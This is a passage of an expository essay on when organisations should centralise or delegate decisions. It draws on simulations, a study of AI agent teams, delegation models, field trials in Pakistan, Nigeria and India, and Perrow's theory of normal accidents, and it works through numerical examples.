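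Both companies combined more discussion with less selfish incentives, which fits the theory. But these are success stories, told partly by the people in charge, and neither company tried one change without the other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek knew of no statistical test of their predictions. They suggested studying an industry where new technology suddenly makes coordination more valuable. If they are right, firms with more biased managers should be more likely to centralise.

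### Honest mistakes and slow agreement

Managers may also pass on wrong information by accident. In *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems*, Veetil (2017) simulated this with a simple sorting task. Numbered agents start in random places along a line and have to get into numerical order. In the centralised version, they report their numbers to a coordinator, who gives each one a place. In the decentralised version, random pairs of neighbours compare numbers and swap places if they seem to be in the wrong order. Agents sometimes report a random number instead of their own.

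If agent 3 tells the coordinator that it is number 5, the coordinator puts it in fifth place. Agent 5 then reports correctly, but its place is taken, so it goes to the nearest free one, perhaps the seventh. This displaces agent 7, and so on. When neighbours compare numbers without a coordinator, a false report causes only one bad swap, which later comparisons can reverse. After 1,000 rounds, the decentralised agents were closer to the right order on average than those the coordinator placed, and their results varied less.

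The decentralised agents took longer to reach the correct order, and the delay grew with their number, because each swap between neighbours can correct only one wrongly ordered pair. A random order of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/4 such pairs on average. Ten agents need about 23 correct swaps, or roughly two each, while 100 agents need 2,475, or about 25 each. The coordinator needs only one report from each agent, however many there are.

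The comparison is somewhat unfair to the coordinator, who asks each agent only once while the neighbours compare numbers repeatedly. Suppose 10% of reports are wrong. If the coordinator asked every agent three times and accepted any number it heard at least twice, at most 2.8% of the agents could mislead it, since at least two of their three reports would have to be wrong. This would take three rounds instead of one. Much of the decentralised system's reliability may therefore come from repetition, which a coordinator can also use if it has a little time.

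Veetil suggests that speed is why most cities have one fire department but many housing agencies. Patacconi's result that urgency moves coordination down a hierarchy is compatible with this, because it concerns who plans the work after someone has set the task. For example, a fire chief can decide which building to save first and let each crew organise its own hoses.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can't easily give the same task to hundreds of companies with different structures, but they can do this with AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, later revised) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so the more computing a team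 used for discussion, the less it had left for the task.

| Arrangement | How it works | Extra turns | Error growth | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work apart, and a program joins their answers unchecked | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate over three rounds | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
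| Centralised | A lead agent directs three others and checks their work | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs, and the others also talk to each other | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The extra turns are the additional steps of reasoning and reply that a team needed compared with a single agent. The centralised teams had slightly more overhead than the decentralised ones. This is not very surprising, because three agents have three links whether they all talk to each other or all report to a leader. A centre reduces the number of links only in larger teams.

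Kim and colleagues estimated the figures for error growth from records of the agents' activity. The figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, so the 17.2 for independent teams doesn't mean that they gave 17.2 times as many wrong answers. The researchers put the corresponding ratio for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the average success rates in the table, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, while the other teams failed about as often as the single agents.

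In the centralised teams, the lead agent both directed the others and checked their work before combining it, while the independent teams had no check at all. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 therefore reflects checking at least as much as central control. The debating teams had no leader but checked one another, and their figure was 7.8. All the teams had to produce one joint answer, so none of them resembles ten districts that each plant their own seed. The experiment is better evidence about how to divide the work behind a decision than about who should have the right to make it.

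Results depended heavily on the task. The table shows how much each team's success rate differed from the single agent's, in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent's success | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
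| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, one agent on a team could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and often ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough. The planning task was to make objects in the video game Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. Teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although every agent could see both, and used up their budget on messages. Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

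Kim and colleagues then used a regression to look for the causes of these differences. Neither overhead (p = 0.611) nor error growth (p = 0.658) had a statistically clear direct effect on success. This doesn't show that they are harmless, because the researchers gave each arrangement one value per measure and used it for every task. With only five arrangements, the regression can hardly separate the effect of overhead from everything else that differs between them.

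The researchers favour the finding that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This makes sense because a strong agent leaves less for a team to improve, and it fits 94% of the model and task combinations they checked in software repair and computer administration. But the regression term that tests it directly was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for having only six kinds of task (p = 0.105).

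The study also tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on the web research task. Single agents succeeded 45%, 36% and 34% of the time, and the best teams 48%, 50% and 48%. The best team was always centralised or decentralised, as before. However, independent teams using either Gemini model did slightly better than a single agent, whereas independent teams of the older models had done much worse. The regression had wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models.

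So the general pattern still holds with newer models, though some of the details change, and this check covers only one task. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The stronger a single agent is, the less a team can improve on it at the same tasks. But people also give stronger agents longer jobs, and some of those will divide into separate parts as easily as the financial analysis did.

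## What happened when officials and managers were given more discretion

Headquarters can stop division managers from exaggerating their needs by letting them decide for themselves. But the managers will then decide partly in their own favour, and they may be less capable than the people at the centre. *Organisational architecture and decision making*, a guide to how firms assign decisions, describes this as a choice between information costs and agency costs. A manager who sets prices for one city knows the customers there, but they may cut prices just to draw buyers from the firm's own branch in the next city.

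### When delegation pays

Suppose the best sowing date in a district is equally likely to be any day of a 60-day season, and the loss is the square of the number of days by which sowing is early or late. The district officer knows the best date but always prefers to sow ten days later, when he has finished other work. If he decides, the loss is 10², or 100. If the ministry decides without asking him, its best choice is the middle of the season, and its average loss is the variance of the date, 60²/12, or 300. Letting him decide is therefore better as long as the delay he prefers is less than about 17 days (√300).

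The ministry could also ask the officer for the date and then choose for itself. But he has a reason to exaggerate, like the division managers, so he can credibly tell it only whether the date falls in the first ten days or the last 50. The ministry then picks the middle of that range, day 5 or day 35. When the true date is day 10, he wants day 20, which is halfway between those two choices. For earlier dates he prefers day 5 and for later ones day 35, so he has no reason to lie. The average loss is 175.

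| Delay the officer wants | Officer decides | Ministry asks, then decides | Ministry decides without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 25 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 days | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| 15 days | 225 | 300 | 300 |
| 20 days | 400 | 300 | 300 |

Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that in examples like this one, the ministry does better by delegating the decision to the officer than by asking for information whenever the officer's answer would be at all useful. He assumed that the ministry can't promise in advance how it will use the answer.

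Poor judgement increases the loss from delegating. If the officer wants a ten-day delay and his estimate of the date has a standard deviation of ten days, the average loss rises to 200, which is still below 300. With a standard deviation of 15 days it rises to 325, and the ministry should choose the middle of the season instead of delegating.

In these examples the officer has his knowledge from the start, like Hayek's person on the spot. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that the right to decide also affects how much people find out. They distinguished the formal right to decide from real authority, which belongs to whoever knows enough to use it. A boss who knows nothing about the options will usually approve what a subordinate recommends. But a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to study the options.

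Removing managers doesn't necessarily give real authority to the people below them. Google's founders abolished engineering managers in 2002, according to David Garvin's account, quoted in *Organisational architecture and decision making*. The experiment ended after a few months because too many engineers were taking their expense reports and personal conflicts directly to Larry Page.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

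Governments have reason to worry about delegating purchases, since an officer who can spend freely can also overpay a friend. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested delegation with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, where procurement officers buy supplies for public offices and government accountants check the paperwork before any money goes out. The trial covered 600 officers in 26 districts. The researchers randomly gave some officers more authority, including cash they could spend without advance approval and a fixed list of documents the accountants could demand. Others could earn bonuses for good value, some received both, and the rest carried on as before. Many offices buy the same standard goods, such as paper, so the researchers could compare what officers paid for similar items.

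More authority lowered prices by about 9% without lowering quality. The bonuses had little effect on average.

Authority saved more where the supervising accountants tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses worked only where the accountants didn't do this, presumably because an officer can't do much to earn a bonus if someone else controls when the vendor gets paid.

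The sowing example assumes that the ministry wants the right thing and only the officer has other aims. In Punjab, the supervisor was also an employee whose behaviour could raise prices. Suppose an officer overpays by 5% when unchecked and by 2% when checked, but vendors add 10% if they expect to wait months for payment. A prompt supervisor lowers the price of a 100-rupee item from 105 rupees to 102, while a slow one raises it to 112.

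Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the extra authority caused the savings, although the trial can't separate the effect of the cash from that of the shorter paperwork. The evidence about supervisors is weaker because slow and prompt accountants were not randomly assigned to districts, so districts with slow ones may differ in other ways. The trial also provides little evidence about purchases such as bridges, where nobody can look up the normal price and an officer has more room to favour a friend.

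### Public projects in Nigeria

Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, studied the Nigerian civil service using independent engineers' assessments of how complete 4,700 public projects were. They also surveyed the 63 organisations responsible for the projects to measure how much autonomy officials had and how much their superiors used incentives and monitoring.

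In a working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, project completion rates were 18% higher where autonomy was one standard deviation greater, and 14% lower where incentives and monitoring were one standard deviation stronger. If a typical organisation finished half of its projects, an 18% higher rate would mean nine more finished projects in every hundred.

These results are correlations across 63 organisations, although they cover a large number of projects. An organisation may give its staff more freedom because they are able. One whose projects keep failing may add monitoring in response, which would make monitoring look harmful. The results agree with the Punjab trial, and slow approvals could explain both, but the Nigerian study can't show whether autonomy itself gets projects finished.

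### Which factories to inspect in Gujarat

Officials can also use discretion to decide where to look for problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution was high despite strict rules, and the regulator chose which industrial plants to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. They also required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

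The extra inspections did little to bring pollution within the legal limit. In a survey at the end of the trial, about 60% of pollution readings from plants without extra inspections were within the limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* that the inspections raised this share by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4, among plants that had not also received a reminder letter. The inspections didn't drive plants out of business either, since 12.3% of plants with extra inspections closed or suspended production, compared with 13.5% of the others.

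The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose itself, so Duflo and colleagues suspected that the random ones went to the wrong plants. Extreme violators matter most because the regulator lets many others go. The supplement implies that the regulator took no further action after about 85% of readings within the limit, and after about 70% of readings more than five times the limit.

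The researchers estimated the value of the regulator's discretion using a model in which the regulator relies on an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution to decide where to send inspectors. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one inspection a year, while the ones that look dirtiest may receive ten. The simulations imply that inspections targeted this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

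The regulator doesn't need very good information to target inspections better than chance. Suppose 10 of 100 plants pollute heavily, and the regulator suspects half of those and a tenth of the others, based on complaints or old records. Inspecting all 14 suspects would catch five heavy polluters, whereas 14 random inspections would catch 1.4 on average. But the regulator never visits the other five, so better monitoring would still help. Duflo and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Gujarat.

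The trial randomised extra inspections but not discretion. It is strong evidence that adding random inspections does little, whereas the threefold advantage of discretion depends on the model. The model measures the value of choosing which plants to visit, not the value of letting inspectors decide what to write down once they arrive.

### Auditors paid by the polluters

Some Gujarati plants also had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, and here discretion did a great deal of harm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The auditors had the knowledge the regulator needed, but they risked losing customers if they reported it honestly.

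*Strengthening environmental audits improves reporting and reduces pollution* (2019) describes a two-year test of an audit reform at 233 plants, compared with 240 that kept the old system. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while independent agencies rechecked a random selection of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

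Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Because the researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random, this is good evidence that the reform worked. The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, and the random rechecks might have improved reporting even if plants had still chosen their auditors.

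Random assignment thus had opposite effects in the two Gujarat trials. The regulator wanted to find dirty plants and knew something about which ones they were, so choosing plants at random wasted that knowledge. Plants used what they knew about auditors to find lenient ones, which assigning auditors at random prevented.

### Firms in the Great Recession

A crisis makes the choice harder for a firm because it can increase both the value of local knowledge and the damage from differing aims. During the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemicals company DuPont wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to handle the crisis. Another wanted to give each product division control over its own business so that it could adjust to its own market. DuPont chose divisional control in September 1921. The Economist Intelligence Unit gave conflicting advice in 2009, recommending decentralising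 in June and centralising in December.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, set out both effects in a simple model. A plant manager knows which of two actions is best for the firm. With probability α it is also the one he prefers. Otherwise he chooses the other, which costs the firm *k*. Headquarters can pay *C* to watch early results, and if they reveal a bad choice, it can reverse the choice, provided it has kept the right to do so. If *P* is the chance that results reveal his choice, the gain from keeping control is

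*P*(1 − α)*k* − *C*

Luck affects results too, which makes a bad choice harder to recognise. Suppose a good choice improves results by 10 and luck moves them by up to 5 either way. A good choice and a bad one then never produce the same result, so headquarters can always tell which was made. Headquarters can tell half of the time if luck moves results by up to 10, and a quarter of the time if luck moves them by up to 20. The table assumes that α is 0.7 and *C* is 12.

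| Effect of luck, either way | Chance that results reveal the choice | Gain from control if *k* = 100 | Gain from control if *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 100% | 18 | 48 |
| Up to 10 | 50% | 3 | 18 |
| Up to 20 | 25% | −4.5 | 3 |

Aghion and colleagues' published formula for *P* gives 67% and 40% in the last two rows, because it assumes that all possible results are equally likely. On either calculation, turbulence favours delegation. But a crisis may also raise *k*, for instance if a local manager refuses to lay off staff. That favours headquarters, and only evidence can show which effect is larger.

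The data came from two surveys of who decided on new products, marketing and hiring, and how much a plant manager could invest without permission. One covered medium-sized manufacturers in ten rich countries in 2006, and 1,330 of these firms had usable sales figures. The other covered conditions at about 8,800 American plants in 2005.

In industries whose exports fell during the recession, sales at the more decentralised firms in the first survey shrank by 8.2% a year, compared with 11.8% at the more centralised ones. At those rates, the decentralised firms would have about 77% of their sales left after three years, and the centralised firms about 69%. Where exports didn't fall, the two groups differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Similarly, in the American survey, the advantage of decentralised plants was 3.5 percentage points larger in industries with falling exports than in other industries.

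Firms choose how much to delegate, so these differences are correlations. The best alternative explanation is that headquarters delegates more to good managers, who would cope well with a crisis under any arrangement. This is less likely because decentralised and centralised firms had grown at similar rates before the recession, and the gap closed again within about five years. The pattern also held in comparisons of more and less independent plants within the same American company. This evidence does not rule out the explanation, though, because good managers may make the most difference in a crisis.

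The researchers also have some evidence for why decentralisation helped. Industries with the worst downturns had the largest increases in turbulence, measured by how often plants added and dropped products. In the American data, decentralisation protected plants in industries where exports fell and product turnover rose. The data fitted two other explanations less well, namely that fear of bankruptcy might bring local managers' aims closer to the firm's, and that coordination costs changed. This supports the value of local knowledge, although product turnover only indirectly measures how much more a plant manager knows than headquarters. Aghion and colleagues do not claim that decentralisation is best in normal times.

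### Judgement and numbers in mutual funds

Who makes a decision affects which facts people bother to collect. The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 2002 that an analyst who must persuade somebody else will look for "hard" information that person can check, such as sales figures. The analyst has little reason to spend a week judging whether a chief executive is honest if he can't prove his conclusion. An analyst who makes the investment himself can use this "soft" information too.

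Garavito (2009), in *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry*, tested the idea on American stock funds. He scored companies by their size, age, number of analysts' forecasts and the proportion of their stock held by institutions, assuming that more hard information exists about large, old and closely watched firms. He scored a fund as more centralised if it had more managers, managed more money, or belonged to a larger family of funds, because these features tend to separate the people who do the research from those who decide.

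Centralised funds held more shares in companies with plenty of hard information, while decentralised funds chose better among companies with mostly soft information. Buying the soft-information shares that decentralised funds held, and betting against those that centralised funds held, would have earned 0.55% a month after adjusting for risk, or 6.8% a year. Centralised funds did better in companies with hard information, but by a smaller margin. Garavito suggests the margin is smaller because hard information is easy to pass on, so competitors soon have it too.

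The results fit Stein's theory, but the scores measure size at least as much as who has the right to decide. A large fund can't easily buy a meaningful stake in a small company without pushing up the price, which could explain why it holds few such shares and perhaps why it does worse with them. Extra managers also count as a sign of centralisation in the score, even if each buys shares independently. Csaszar's study of mutual funds, by contrast, separated managers who acted alone from those who had to agree. Garavito therefore shows more convincingly that large and small fund organisations invest differently than that centralised decisions are the cause.

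Several studies found that large banks were at a disadvantage in lending to small businesses, which have few figures to show a distant head office, but Garavito notes that later work called the evidence inconclusive. Large banks may also have found ways to reduce this disadvantage, such as credit scores. A score turns part of a loan officer's judgement into a number that anyone in the bank can use, so the bank has less need to let the officer decide. It leaves out whatever the officer noticed but could not quantify, and that information matters more to an investor in a new company than to a bank lending against a building.

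## Dividing decisions between the centre and the parts

A bank can let its loan officers judge new customers while head office sets the interest rates. Most organisations divide their decisions similarly, so they have to consider separately whether the centre should make each one.

### A seed, a grain standard and a quarantine

Besides the seed, the ten districts need a standard for the grain their shared mill accepts and a way to quarantine a crop disease. The table sorts the three decisions.

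| | Choice of seed | Mill's grain standard | Quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local variation | Large, because soils differ | Small | Large in when a district needs it, small in what to do |
| Urgency | Months to decide | Months to decide | Days |
| Need to match | Small, if the grain suits the mill | Large | Large, since one open road can undo the other closures |
| Effect on other districts | Small | Moderate, through the mill | Large |
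| Recovery from a mistake | Usually possible | Possible, but slow | Perhaps impossible |
| Who should decide | Each district | Ministry | Ministry sets the rule, local inspector applies it |

Whether the grain standard sets the moisture limit at 13% or 14% matters little, as long as all ten districts use the same limit. Once the ministry has set it, districts can plant different seeds without causing problems at the mill. Centralising one decision can therefore make it easier to decentralise another.

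It is harder to decide whether the district or the ministry should order the quarantine. Suppose closing a district's roads would lose it trade worth 0.3 of a harvest, and an uncontained blight would destroy 1.5 harvests elsewhere. If the spots on a leaf have probability *p* of being blight, closing the roads saves 1.5*p* harvests on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 20%. The district would still rather keep its roads open, because the harvests saved are elsewhere. The ministry would count those harvests, but if its order takes a week and half the damage happens in that time, closing the roads saves only 0.75*p* and is worthwhile only when *p* is above 40%.

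The ministry can avoid both problems by fixing the 20% rule in advance and letting an inspector on the spot apply it. The inspector shouldn't depend on the district for his pay, or he may behave like the auditors whom Gujarat's polluters hired. The rule works only for diseases that the ministry foresaw.

Large local variation doesn't always favour letting the districts decide. In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2015) show that a centralised firm can adapt better to local conditions even when local managers know more about them and have nearly the same aims. The two districts that share harvesting machines illustrate one way this can happen. When matching sowing dates mattered as much as meeting local needs, a district that couldn't count on the other to follow moved its date by only a third of its local need. A centre whose reports explained 70% of the variance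 in local needs would move it by 42% of that need on average.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The American economist Wallace Oates stated the best-known general rule in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem concerns a public service that benefits only the district receiving it and costs the same whether central or local government provides it. If each local government provides the efficient amount for its own residents, the result is at least as good as that of any uniform amount the central government could provide.

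Suppose the districts employ crop advisers, who cost 10 tons of grain a year each. The first adviser adds 13.5 tons to the harvest in five districts and 17.5 tons in the other five. Each further adviser adds 1 ton less than the one before. The first group should hire four advisers and the second group eight. If the ministry sends six to every district, the first group has two advisers who cost more than they add, and the second lacks two who would have been worth hiring. Each district ends up 2 tons a year worse off than if it had chosen for itself.

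Small departures from Oates's assumptions can reverse the result. If the ministry can hire each adviser for a third of a ton less than the districts can, or about 3% less, it saves 2 tons on the six it sends to each district. That offsets the loss from sending every district the same number. Advice may also spread to other districts. If each adviser adds *e* tons elsewhere, districts that ignore this benefit hire too few, and the loss is *e*²/2 tons per district. A ministry that counts the benefit but sends every district the same number still loses 2 tons per district, so it does better than the districts when *e* is above 2.

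The theorem depends largely on the assumption of uniformity. A ministry that knew each district's needs could send four advisers to some and eight to others. Oates later defended the assumption, arguing that central governments lack the information to do this and face political pressure to treat everyone alike. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped it in a 2003 model, where the drawback of central provision comes instead from legislators competing for spending in their own districts. The theorem also leaves out urgency and the risk of irrecoverable loss, so it would be a poor guide to the quarantine.

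### Grouping tasks that affect each other

Many decisions depend on each other. A new seed may need a different fertiliser and a different planting machine, and somebody has to make sure the three work together. An organisation can reduce this work by putting tasks that affect each other in the same unit, which is the practical use of Simon's idea of near-decomposability.

Qian, Roland and Xu (2006), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, compare two ways of dividing decisions. In the M-form, each unit handles every task for one region or product, as General Motors' car divisions did. In the U-form, each unit handles one function for the whole organisation, as a sales department does. For example, a regional manager in an M-form can match seed to fertiliser on their own. In a U-form, the seed and fertiliser departments must both report to a top manager,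 who matches the two for every region at once. This avoids repeating the work in each region, but it fails if either report is wrong. If each report is independently right 90% of the time, both are right 81% of the time. With seven departments, all the reports are right only 48% of the time.

Regional units can also try a reform in one place first. Suppose reforming two regions gains a total of 100 a year permanently if it works and loses 100 in its only year if it fails. Money next year is worth 90% of money now, so a permanent gain of 100 a year is worth 1,000. Training costs 100 for each regional manager, or 100 in total for the top manager of a functional organisation. If the reform works with probability *p*, trying it in one region and extending it a year later if it succeeds is worth 910*p* − 150. Starting in both regions at once is worth 1,100*p* − 300. In a functional organisation,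 the reform is worth 1,100*p* − 200 if reports are always right, and 891*p* − 200 if each of two reports is right 90% of the time.

| Chance that the reform works | Regional units, trial first | Regional units, all at once | Functional units, perfect reports | Functional units, 90% reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | −80 | 20 | −22 |
| 50% | 305 | 250 | 350 | 246 |
| 90% | 669 | 690 | 790 | 602 |

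The trial is most useful for changes that are unlikely to succeed, because a failure costs less and the second region never pays for training. In the model, a functional organisation gains nothing by changing one function first, because it would have to fit the new seed to the old fertiliser and then, a year later, to the new one. It could try both changes in a single region, but Qian and colleagues think this would overload the top manager, who would have to run the old and new systems at the same time.

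They support the model with the history of two planned economies. The Soviet Union organised its economy by industry, and its planning agency handled about 12 million indicators. China organised its economy mainly by region, and its central planners never handled more than 1,000. Steelmaking was well understood, which should favour functional units. Soviet steel output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967, while China's started from a similar level in 1969 and reached 61.6 million in 1989.

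Farm reform was more uncertain. In the Soviet Union, any change in grain production involved at least seven ministries, and in 1989 the leadership launched land leasing nationwide. In the late 1970s, China began household farming in a few of its more than 2,000 counties. The share of Chinese rural households farming for themselves rose from 14% in 1980 to 80% in 1982 and over 98% in 1984.

These comparisons fit the model but hardly test it. Qian and colleagues relied on their own judgement of which reforms had been likely to succeed, and they already knew the results. Soviet steel mills were also still recovering from the war in 1947, which made fast growth easier. American companies offer some further support, since large car and chemical firms adopted product divisions while five of the eight largest steelmakers kept functional departments.

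Grouping tasks fails when they affect each other in every direction. Regional offices keep seed and fertiliser together but separate the ten districts' harvests, which all go to the same mill. Grouping also doesn't settle who decides. *Seeds of change*, an article on reorganisations, points out that researchers often treat functional units as centralised and divisions as decentralised, although an organisation can choose how to group tasks and who decides separately. China's provinces were largely self-contained, yet a small central committee set their grain quotas during the famine.

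### Passing up only the hard cases

Another design divides decisions of a single kind by difficulty. In Garicano (2000), *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists. This reduces the total learning needed, because one specialist's knowledge of rare problems serves many workers, but explaining each case takes time.

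Suppose there are 100 kinds of crop disease, each takes a day to learn, and the 20 most common kinds make up 80% of cases. Ten district officers who each learned everything would spend 1,000 days on it. If they each learn the 20 common kinds and one specialist learns the other 80, the total is 280 days. Officers typically stay five years, so this saves 144 days a year. If the districts see 500 cases a year in total, 100 go to the specialist. The arrangement saves time overall if explaining each of those cases to the specialist takes less than about a day and a half of people's time. A telephone that shortens explanations would make it worthwhile to refer more cases to the specialist, while a good handbook that shortens learning would make it worthwhile for officers to handle more themselves.

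Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, used data on American lawyers' earnings and firms to estimate that this kind of organisation raises the industry's output by at least 30%. The estimate comes from fitting a model that assumes hierarchies work in this way, so it depends on the model being right. In 2014, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of the field, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, described the evidence as supportive but still at an early stage.

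The design depends on officers recognising the cases they can't solve. A new blight that looks like an ordinary leaf spot will never reach the specialist, because the officer thinks he has solved the case. Hard cases can also arrive together. A specialist who can handle 100 a year can't handle 60 in one week, and a new disease is most likely to be spreading in such a week.

### Searching separately, then together

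The division of authority can also change over time. *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, a 2003 simulation by Nicolaj Siggelkow and Daniel Levinthal, compared firms that always decided centrally, firms whose two divisions always decided separately, and firms that began with separate divisions and later switched to central decisions. When most of a firm's activities affected each other, the firms that switched did best in the long run.

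For example, suppose two divisions each earn 5 with their old methods. If one adopts a new method, it earns 6 and the other earns 3. If both adopt it, each earns 7. Head office tests one change at a time and keeps it only if total earnings rise, so it rejects the first change, which lowers the total from 10 to 9. Divisions that decide for themselves both adopt the method, because the first gains by switching and the second then gains by switching too. This brings the total to 14. But each division can also take the best machines in the busiest week, which earns it 1 more and costs the other 3. Both do so, and the total falls back to 10. If head office then takes back control, it stops the divisions from taking the machines and keeps the new method, so the total returns to 14.

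A head office that tested pairs of changes would have found the answer at once. Testing every combination is easy with two choices, but 20 yes-or-no choices have over a million combinations. Letting divisions search separately costs money at first, and in Siggelkow and Levinthal's simulations this phase generally had to last longer when activities were more closely connected. Separate search doesn't guarantee the reunited firm a better starting point, and managers who have run their own divisions may resist giving them up.

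Yacht designers have done something similar. According to *Dealing with complexity* (2015), Team New Zealand first worked almost entirely on the hull, using only simple keels and ignoring masts and sails. Once it had a robust hull, it moved on to designing a whole yacht.

The parts may also come to act alike without central orders. *Conformity* (Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall, 2025) simulated chains of five similar branches, each with four choices to make. It measured performance as a share of the best possible and the branches' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Under central control, performance was 0.85 and similarity 0.74. With independent branches, performance rose to 0.92 but similarity fell to 0.26. When branch managers also liked to match other branches, similarity rose back to 0.76 if they all watched one leading branch. If the branches were instead arranged in a circle and each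 watched one neighbour, performance reached 0.95.

This worked only when the branches didn't affect each other's results. When they did, similarity among independent branches was at most 0.65, below the level under central control. The gain in similarity also disappeared if the branches' markets were less alike or their managers cared less about conforming. The simulated head office was also handicapped, because it looked at only a few random combinations of proposals at a time. As Khodzhimatov and colleagues acknowledge, a chain whose branches all copy one leader is close to a centralised one. It is therefore equally exposed to the leader's mistakes.

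### Local trials and central adoption

A ministry can let a few districts try a policy and then extend what works to the rest of the country. This makes use of parallel trials without leaving every district to work out the lesson for itself. China has done this on a large scale since the 1980s, under the slogan "from point to surface". The central government usually sets the aim and chooses the provinces, which then pick cities or counties to work out the details.

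Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, examined how well the government learned from these trials. The working-paper version covers 633 trials by 98 central ministries and commissions between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% took place in areas better off than the rest. Nearly half of this bias seems to reflect politicians' interests, since ambitious local leaders were keener to take part and ministers favoured places where they had political ties. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, and this extra spending did not continue when the policy went national.

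The government could have allowed for all this, but apparently did so only in part. Trials were more likely to become national policy if they took place in richer places, or in places that received a windfall from land sales, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's quality. After a policy went national, it helped places resembling the trial sites more than it helped other places. The windfalls are the strongest evidence because they came by chance, whereas a ministry may choose rich sites for good policies and poor sites for doubtful ones.

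Suppose a policy costs 3 per district. Before that cost, it gains 6 in districts with good soil and loses 2 in the others. If half the districts have good soil, the average gain is 2, which is less than the cost, so the ministry shouldn't adopt the policy everywhere. But if four-fifths of the trials are on good soil, the average gain in the trials is 4.4 and the policy looks worthwhile. The ministry could avoid the mistake by adopting the policy only where the soil is good.

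There are still reasons to start with capable districts. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) suggests that they may be better at working out the details, which gives the others useful experience. Choosing at random can also produce an unrepresentative sample. With five good districts and five poor ones, three picked at random will all be of the same kind one time in six. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) found in its calculations that the worst policy was to choose the most promising sites and assume that everywhere else would respond the same way. A policymaker who corrected for the choice of sites lost less.

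### Perrow's dilemma

All these designs need either time to share information or a good idea of what might go wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that some systems allow neither.

Perrow classified systems by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so people must respond at once in a set way, which Perrow thought required central authority. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways nobody expected, so the operators on the spot need the freedom to investigate.

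| | Expected interactions | Unexpected interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing: either arrangement works | Universities: local discretion |
| Tight coupling | Dams: central control | Nuclear plants: both, which conflict |

A nuclear plant needs its operators to follow orders immediately but also to stop and question them. Perrow concluded that no organisation could do both reliably, and that serious accidents in such systems were rare but inevitable. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

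Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of organisations that did dangerous work but seldom failed. On American aircraft carriers, they found that officers gave orders by rank in quiet periods. When many planes were landing, whoever had the relevant skill made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something wrong on deck. Constant training and overlapping checks made this possible. The psychologist Karl Weick argued that such organisations centralise first, by teaching everyone the same assumptions, and can then trust people to act alone.

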